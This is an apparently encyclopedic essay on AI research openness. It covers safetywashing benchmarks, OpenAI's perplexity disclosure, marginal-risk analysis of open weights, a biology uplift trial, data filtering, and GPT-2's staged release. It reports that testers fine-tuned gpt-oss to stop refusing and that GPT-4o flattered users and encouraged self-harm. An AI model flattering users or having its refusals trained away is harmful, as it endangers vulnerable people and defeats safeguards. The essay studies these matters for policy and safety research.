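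An academic at the University of Melbourne said that his colleagues were going to publish something anyway, and he would rather they published interpretability research than plain capabilities work. James Payor, however, considered Anthropic's research excellent but harmful to publish, because improving models seems easier than understanding them and attracts far more people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which keeps most of its research private, said he would ideally like a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to build stronger AI.

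Hobbhahn and Chan proposed what they called differential publishing, in which researchers publish low-risk work widely and first show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people. The intermediate options are forums where many readers care about safety and, for a wider audience, arXiv. The scheme is sensible, but it disadvantages academics and newcomers. Universities give little credit for forum posts and none for private documents, and the trusted circle usually leaves out newcomers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, feared that barriers to sharing would harm a young field, and told beginners to worry less because a first project is unlikely to change anything. He and Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, both thought that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing. Lewis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after the bird flu dispute.

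Some academics consider better models a reason to do interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits studies of attention with many fundamental improvements. Its list of successes is longer than Chan's, partly because it counts informal analysis as interpretability. The essay also urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to better models. A researcher who follows this advice will be trying to produce the effect that capabilities caution is meant to avoid.

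### Measuring the overlap

Most of this debate relies on intuition about which research helps safety and which helps capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap by checking whether more capable models automatically do better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to show progress. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

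They first collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, such as mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, then gave them the single weighting of the tests along which the models differed most. This weighting accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

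capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled result on a test and w is the weight of that test. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

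| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
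| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A developer can therefore raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. The high figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also support the complaint that "alignment", in the sense of pleasing users, is hard to distinguish from making a better product. But the overlap is far from universal. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so work on that fault addresses a problem that greater capability had not fixed.

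Results can also depend on how researchers measure a property. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, one measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%. They concluded that nobody can tell by argument alone which benchmarks are distinct from capabilities, and asked the creators of new benchmarks to report how strongly these correlate with capabilities.

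This is good evidence about benchmarks, but only indirect evidence for being cautious about advancing capabilities. It shows that capable models tend to score well on many safety tests, not that publishing a safety method makes models more capable or how many days sooner that would happen. Even where the correlation is low, a safety technique, such as one for reducing flattery, could contain an idea that is useful elsewhere. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

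Some of the same researchers later tried to build a test without the overlap. Their 2025 benchmark, MASK, first elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them, so ignorance does not count as dishonesty. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The two can be separated, at least in a test, which suggests that some safety research could also avoid helping capabilities.

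### Which information to share

If the effects of openness differ from one kind of research to another, the policy should too. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but he worried about the period when somebody is about to build very advanced AI. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to check that its system is safe, but if everyone shares code and science, nobody is far ahead and any developer that delays may lose the race. Sharing safety techniques and goals does not have this drawback, and he thought it was probably good in the long term too.

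Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had read a draft when she proposed a compromise in a 2016 blog post, *Clopen AI*. She wanted researchers to keep sharing papers and data, which science needs most, but to withhold the complete code for a human-level AI. They could publish the code that defines the system's goals, so that the public could judge them, but not the code for achieving them. She believed papers were fairly safe to publish because rebuilding a system from a description is hard. Raff's success at rebuilding published methods weakens that argument, though he did not rebuild anything on the scale of a leading model.

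Anthropic adopted a version of this division. The company said in its March 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it generally doesn't publish capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish interpretability research, including the paper that inspired H3. Because the policy sorts research by purpose, it can't screen out capabilities externalities, which are by definition unintended. The policy also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors.

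Krakovna and Bostrom were writing mainly about how to build AI. Information about what existing models can do contains no method, but it can still speed up development, because an impressive result attracts money and shows rivals what is possible. Christiano argued in 2023 for sharing it anyway. He thought engineers who work with language models every day already have a good sense of their abilities, so they learn little from a published evaluation, while lawmakers and other outsiders learn much more. Evaluations also make a developer less likely to underestimate its own model and so take too few precautions. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

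He wrote the post at the request of ARC Evals, a team at his research centre that tested models for dangerous abilities. The team was less open than he wanted. Its report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had tested.

Christiano was confident partly because he believed agents were a fairly safe way to build powerful AI, since they break a task into steps that people can follow. In a reply to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a commenter agreed that sharing was probably good but expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks, which leaves fewer steps to inspect. The reasoning models companies have built since fit the commenter's forecast better. This weakens Christiano's case for not worrying about faster progress on agents, but not his point that outsiders have more to learn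 from an evaluation than engineers do.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed information that Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, described as a closely guarded trade secret at most leading companies. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. Its logarithm is the average

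log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

over the N tokens of a test text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

Pachocki reported scores on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks that AI systems could make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, too fast for research on monitoring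 those systems to keep up.

He therefore proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gave was finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Advocates of capabilities caution would normally object to such a disclosure because it shows rivals how far pretraining can go and what they might gain. Pachocki's reply is, in effect, that companies can't agree to slow down without a shared measure of their progress.

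Perplexity is a doubtful measure for that purpose. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the disclosure but noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it. Pachocki acknowledged this gap. He also conceded that laboratories use different test texts and training data, that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

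Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for one of its models. It could make the comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test text and divides text into tokens in the same way, which may not be true of other companies. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to release its figures too, but noted that securities law might make this difficult until mid-December because the company had recently sold shares to the public. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki had set neither a first limit nor a date for one. OpenAI's competitors therefore already have the figures, but the companies have not yet negotiated the limit that was supposed to justify releasing them.

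## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A paper on imitating voices could help a criminal impersonate a company's chief executive, but it could also help a bank detect the fraud. The worry about misuse therefore depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) identifies factors that determine which side gains more. The analysis leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a result that it finds favours attackers could still be worth publishing.

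### What each side gains

Publication doesn't help attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. It also doesn't help attackers who can't understand a result or lack the means to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply a result but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what researchers release. A new idea mostly helps experts who had almost reached it on their own. Code helps less skilled people, since an expert could write it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

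Defenders also gain little from research that tells them what they already know or would soon have found. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this likely for companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers. New knowledge helps defenders only if somebody works on a remedy, an effective one exists, and the people at risk adopt it. Some dangers have hardly any remedy. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, for example, would have made countries such as India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but not to protect their own.

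### Why disclosure works for software

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program usually warns the developer, allows some time for a fix, and then publishes. This works well because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to users. Attackers might also have found the flaw already, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publication therefore gives attackers relatively little new information, and it pushes the developer to act.

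The same custom worked badly for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security without checking that those arguments applied to AI. OpenAI described its delayed release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Researchers at the University of Washington justified releasing Grover, a model that writes fake news, by arguing that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

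Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. By 2019, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The fraud succeeded because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. A program might detect the fake, but using it would require monitoring phone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When the Grover team discarded the generated articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team trained the detector on many of them.

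Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They had no data on how large that fraction is, and their AI examples mostly concern impersonation and fake text, which are especially hard to defend against. If someone uses AI to find software flaws, however, programmers can still distribute a fix.

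### Flaws that outsiders find

Developers also overlook problems in their own systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that wide scrutiny of earlier digital technologies revealed harms their makers had missed, particularly when members of the affected groups took part. The 25 researchers come mostly from universities and nonprofits, but a few worked for companies with an interest in open models, including Meta.

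Some of this scrutiny requires weights, because researchers can't examine the inside of a model that they can only question through a company's website. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the release of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced. Outsiders can find other flaws without the weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The reply is therefore a convincing case for letting outsiders test models, but a weaker one for releasing the weights of every model.

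Defenders can also use open models. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that used language models to improve OSS-Fuzz, a tool that searches software for bugs. They expected defenders to keep an advantage because they have better access to their own systems. Zhang (2026) doubts this in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang argues that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them and may not trust an unreliable AI tool inside an important system. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in the short term. Both views could be right, since attackers can use a new model immediately and defenders may need months to fix the flaws it finds.

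### Marginal risk

If people can already find instructions for something dangerous through a web search, a model that repeats them adds little danger. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement on this approach, and it has since come up in debates over legislation.

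Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps and try them on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Assess the risk without open models | Hackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already produce such images |
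| Assess existing defences | Defenders use similar tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Websites can remove the images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models make images of specific people easy to produce, with real victims |
| Consider new defences | AI can help defenders find flaws and detect attacks | Many models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
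| State the uncertainties | Defenders may not keep their access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws and considerable for the images. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker. By 2026, as Zhang notes, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities.

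Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those studies may still be correct, but their gaps help explain why experts could read the same research and disagree. A study that considers only what a model can do will sound more alarming than one that also counts existing defences.

Marginal risk also depends on what a release is compared with. The same release may add a lot of risk compared with web search and very little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to evade. An assessment of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits or include dangers that nobody has foreseen. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside the possibility of AI systems seizing control, so their method addresses misuse but not the worry that openness speeds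 up dangerous AI.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year and 2% succeed, so there are 200 successful attacks. After a model's release 3% succeed, which makes 300. The marginal risk is 100 successful attacks a year. If the release also makes new defences possible, and they stop a share d of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the release breaks even when:

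300 × (1 − d) = 200, so d = 1/3

Suppose a published model makes attackers more likely to succeed, raising the number of successful attacks from 200 to 300. New defences must stop a third of those attacks to bring the number back to 200. If the model also doubles the number of people who attempt attacks, there are 600 successful attacks without the new defences, and the defences must stop two thirds of them. If the defences take a year to spread, they do not help the first year's additional victims.

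### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Real figures for such a calculation are scarce, especially for biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public experiment. It tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that stood in for the dangerous work. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial gives some idea of how much an equally capable open-weight model could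 help.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

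Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. If the same multiples applied to the invented 2% success rate for attacks, which is a large assumption, the new rate could be from about 1.5% to 5.2%. Defences might not need to improve, or they might have to stop 62% of attacks to bring the rate back to 2%.

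The trial was too small to narrow this down, because far fewer people finished than expected. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what a beginner could do in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that they made no difference. It provides no evidence about experts. Participants also didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which would have stopped many of them in real life. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

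### OpenAI's test of its own open models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether attackers could train the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, that means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

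Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to estimate the harm an attacker could do with a model whose weights are public. They assumed the attacker had technical experts and millions of dollars for computing. As such an attacker might, they trained copies of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. They kept these copies private. This is more realistic than checking how often the original model refuses, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

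Wallace and colleagues compared the altered copies of gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, the altered copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was roughly level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. In hacking, no version outperformed o3, and none could break into a simulated network without hints. On most of the biology tests, some open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

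OpenAI didn't give the rival open models in the comparison the same additional training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated its own model's marginal risk. But its training material was limited, so determined attackers might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The company was also judging a product it wanted to release. The model was perhaps not far below the High threshold either, as OpenAI had already decided in July to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

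### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on an ordinary collection of text and others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that someone could misuse. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and the strictest version left out everything flagged. In another version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

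The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous topics and as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens of biology text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given other safeguards after they were built.

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard helped, but nothing they tried held up when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied passages. This may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage has less need of the model.

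Nobody can yet be confident that filtering works as well for the largest models. The models in the experiment were small, and the unfiltered one got only half the questions right on a multiple-choice test of the topic, where guessing would get a quarter right. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology collections for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on the model's ability. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering is more durable when developers remove a whole field than when they target a niche subject or a habit such as being offensive. They consider it an open question whether filtering could suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

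O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models. By Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, this should favour defenders, because any developer can adopt the filter and attackers gain little from reading about it. But each developer has to choose to adopt it, and filtering can't remove knowledge from models that people have already downloaded.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that underestimates the risk of a closed model can correct the mistake. OpenAI did this when it replaced a flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

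Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they publish them, so they have to weigh the benefits and harms over the whole future of the release. Later tools could make the same weights more useful to attackers, and a defence that works today could fail. There is therefore some value in waiting, since the developer can still publish later. The Chinese company Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI helped to write. The company first had selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Waiting also has a drawback, because defenders and researchers go without the model in the meantime.

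How much time a company can gain by keeping its weights private depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. In June Zhang cited an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI, and thought open models had already caught up in some areas. Such estimates depend on the benchmarks used, since an open model may match a closed one on mathematics questions and still be worse at long practical tasks.

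A lead of several months helps defenders if they use it to prepare, for instance by repairing software with the closed model before attackers have anything comparable. But so short a lead also means that dangers in closed models are likely to reach open ones fairly soon. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons, including biological ones. If open models lagged by a year or less, ones of similar general ability should have appeared by mid-2026. Whether they are equally dangerous depends on what they learned in training, and can't be determined from a benchmark of general ability.

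### How small increases add up

A serious drawback of judging each release against earlier ones is that small increases in risk can add up, because every new open model makes the baseline for the next one more dangerous. Suppose again that 2% of attacks succeed, and that each release raises the rate by a tenth of its current level. The first release raises it to only 2.2%, but after ten releases it is about 5.2%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

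OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss included R1 and two other recent open models from Chinese companies. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a series of modest releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question partly addressed absolute risk, because the threshold for High doesn't move when a rival releases a model. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open models, since a closed model's developer can still screen users and block misuse.

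Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this kind of marginal reasoning in 2020. They thought researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that a paper adds little to existing work, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This avoids the gradual increase in risk, but it can also lead a cautious developer to give up the benefits of a release while its competitors put equivalent models online anyway. A developer acting alone can better judge what its decision will change by considering the marginal risk. A government, or a group of developers acting together, could stop the whole series of releases and should therefore consider the total risk.

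## GPT-2 and the first large dispute over a withheld model

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to work openly. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to share patents, encourage publication, and collaborate freely with other institutions. Donors had committed $1 billion. The founders argued that a laboratory that did not need to earn money could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

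OpenAI qualified its promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It said that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important, which is close to the distinction Bostrom had drawn a year earlier. But the Charter included no test for deciding which results to withhold.

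### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI first acted on this expectation with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue for a page or more in the style of a news story. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. Others contained odd mistakes, such as fires burning under water.

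OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it was concerned that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected some groups to reproduce the model anyway, and hoped only to limit their number at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do.

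| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What else OpenAI released | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text | The full model could make deception and abuse cheaper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes | Much less risky than the full model, and many groups could already train one like it |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model-sharing contract | Minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications, and lessons from partners |
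| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

In May OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions with selected partners. Four institutions eventually studied them: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

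*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own full account, presents the small February model as the first step of a staged release, in which a developer publishes larger versions one after another while watching for misuse. But in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced the staged plan in May, so the early critics were objecting to OpenAI withholding a model that it might never have published.

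### What the critics objected to

One complaint, reported by The Verge that February, was that withholding the model stopped other researchers from checking the work. Outsiders could not test the full model, but they had some evidence because OpenAI posted hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each of its best examples had taken. Several groups also rebuilt the method within six months, despite the secrecy.

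Rebuilding GPT-2 took money, though. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, told The Verge that the decision to withhold it had "put academics at a big disadvantage". She argued that most academics could not afford the computing power, but that a government wanting to spread propaganda could easily afford it.

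The cost of training Grover, a fake-news model whose largest version had the same design and size as GPT-2, supports her argument. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) put it at $25,000, plus $10,000 for collecting the data. A state could easily afford this, but it is a lot of money for a doctoral student. Withholding the weights could still slow down spammers and small political groups that couldn't train such a model themselves. Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, said the company was considering how to give more people access. The partnerships that followed gave access to only four institutions.

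Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting misinformation, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. He said people who produce fake news mostly copy and rearrange existing stories, so writing quality rarely limits them. Spam filters also check signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity. OpenAI came to share part of this view. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that such signals would remain central to fighting abuse however convincing the text became. Brundage replied to Rao that OpenAI had meant to warn about a whole class of increasingly capable systems, and that it "should have been more precise". That is a reason to prepare for later models, but not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

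Critics also blamed OpenAI for alarming press coverage. It had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, under an agreement to publish at the same time. One headline described an artificial intelligence so powerful that it "must be kept locked up for the good of humanity". Brundage said the company had told journalists that the model sometimes failed, and had hoped they would report the failures they found. OpenAI couldn't control the headlines, but it had refused academics the access it gave reporters, so few independent experts could correct the coverage.

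Some people called the affair a publicity stunt. In August VentureBeat reported this charge and noted that OpenAI had changed its nonprofit status in March and had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Both events came after the February announcement, so although they may have made the charge more believable, they don't show what OpenAI's motive was.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of possible abuses without a rigorous assessment of the risks, so outsiders could neither judge the decision properly nor work on remedies. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, partly because OpenAI had set no date for publishing what it had withheld. Shevlane and Dafoe later rejected the comparison too. EFF's criticisms were sound in February. By November, OpenAI had answered many of them by releasing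 the full model and a long report on misuse, detection and bias, but the report came too late for anyone to use it to judge the original decision when it was made.

EFF also feared that large private laboratories would come to see withholding as acceptable. OpenAI released no more open-weight language models until gpt-oss, and even then it kept "its most valuable IP under wraps", according to Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The GPT-2 decision may have made later secrecy easier to defend, but commercial interests could explain that secrecy just as well.

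### Two defences

In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Ryan Lowe defended the company but doubted that anyone could yet say whether this model deserved so much caution. Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, disclosed that he had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017. He first imagined a model that could write unlimited human-quality text on any topic. Such a model would let people who can't afford to hire thousands of writers run large disinformation campaigns, and would let governments expand the ones they already run. The volume would matter because people are influenced by how many others seem to share an opinion, even a senseless one.

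Lowe accepted that the accusations about hype contained "grains of truth", and that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for its motives. But he thought the field needed standards for releasing research whatever those motives were. Some companies already reviewed their work before release, and nobody outside knew what standards they applied. He proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for authors, modelled on the reproducibility checklist. He also worried that sarcastic remarks by famous researchers would teach students to dismiss the social effects of their work.

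Lowe's main argument is that researchers should agree on rules before a more dangerous case arises. Critics could be right that GPT-2 was harmless without refuting this argument, but it also doesn't show that withholding GPT-2 was correct.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, by the Stanford student Eric Zelikman, made a more specific case. Zelikman was most worried about astroturfing, the practice of faking public support for a cause. Someone had submitted fake comments when the US communications regulator was ending its net neutrality rules, but they were easy to spot because they followed almost the same format. A language model could word each one differently. Comments are also short, so GPT-2's tendency to contradict itself in long texts would hardly matter. This is a good answer to Rao, whose examples were news stories and spam, because copying existing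 text can't produce thousands of comments that all look different.

Zelikman disagreed with people who called GPT-2 a minor improvement, citing its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage. Lower perplexity is better, and GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and roughly 1 to 2 for people. He also doubted that the public could easily adapt. Websites could verify every user, people could talk only to those they already trusted, or everyone could write longer posts that were harder to fake, but each would take away something people value about the internet.

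Zelikman conceded that somebody would probably publish an equivalent of GPT-2 within a few months, and that the governments and corporations with most to gain could build their own. He wanted nonprofit institutions to receive the model under contract, and lawmakers to use the time to respond. He would have preferred a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers could deal with the problem within any particular period. By his account, much of the benefit of withholding GPT-2 would come from drawing attention to the problem and letting researchers practise on a case with lower stakes.

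### The students who released a copy

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet released a full-size copy. The companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs had also held back larger models. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced he would publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

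Later that month, two recent master's students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of a full-size replica. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to reproduce. They wanted to show that people outside a rich, elite laboratory could reproduce it, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

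One group's release made the restraint of all the others ineffective, an example of the unilateralist's curse. Because of it, the public waited about six months for a model like the full GPT-2, rather than the nearly nine months OpenAI took to publish its own.

OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the students assembled their own collection of web pages, which they called OpenWebText. In April 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

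### Grover and the detection of fake text

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a model called Grover, shared OpenAI's worry about fake news but concluded that such models should be released. Grover could write a whole article from a headline. When paid raters scored propaganda for trustworthiness on a scale up to 3, the human-written originals averaged 2.19 and Grover's rewrites averaged 2.42.

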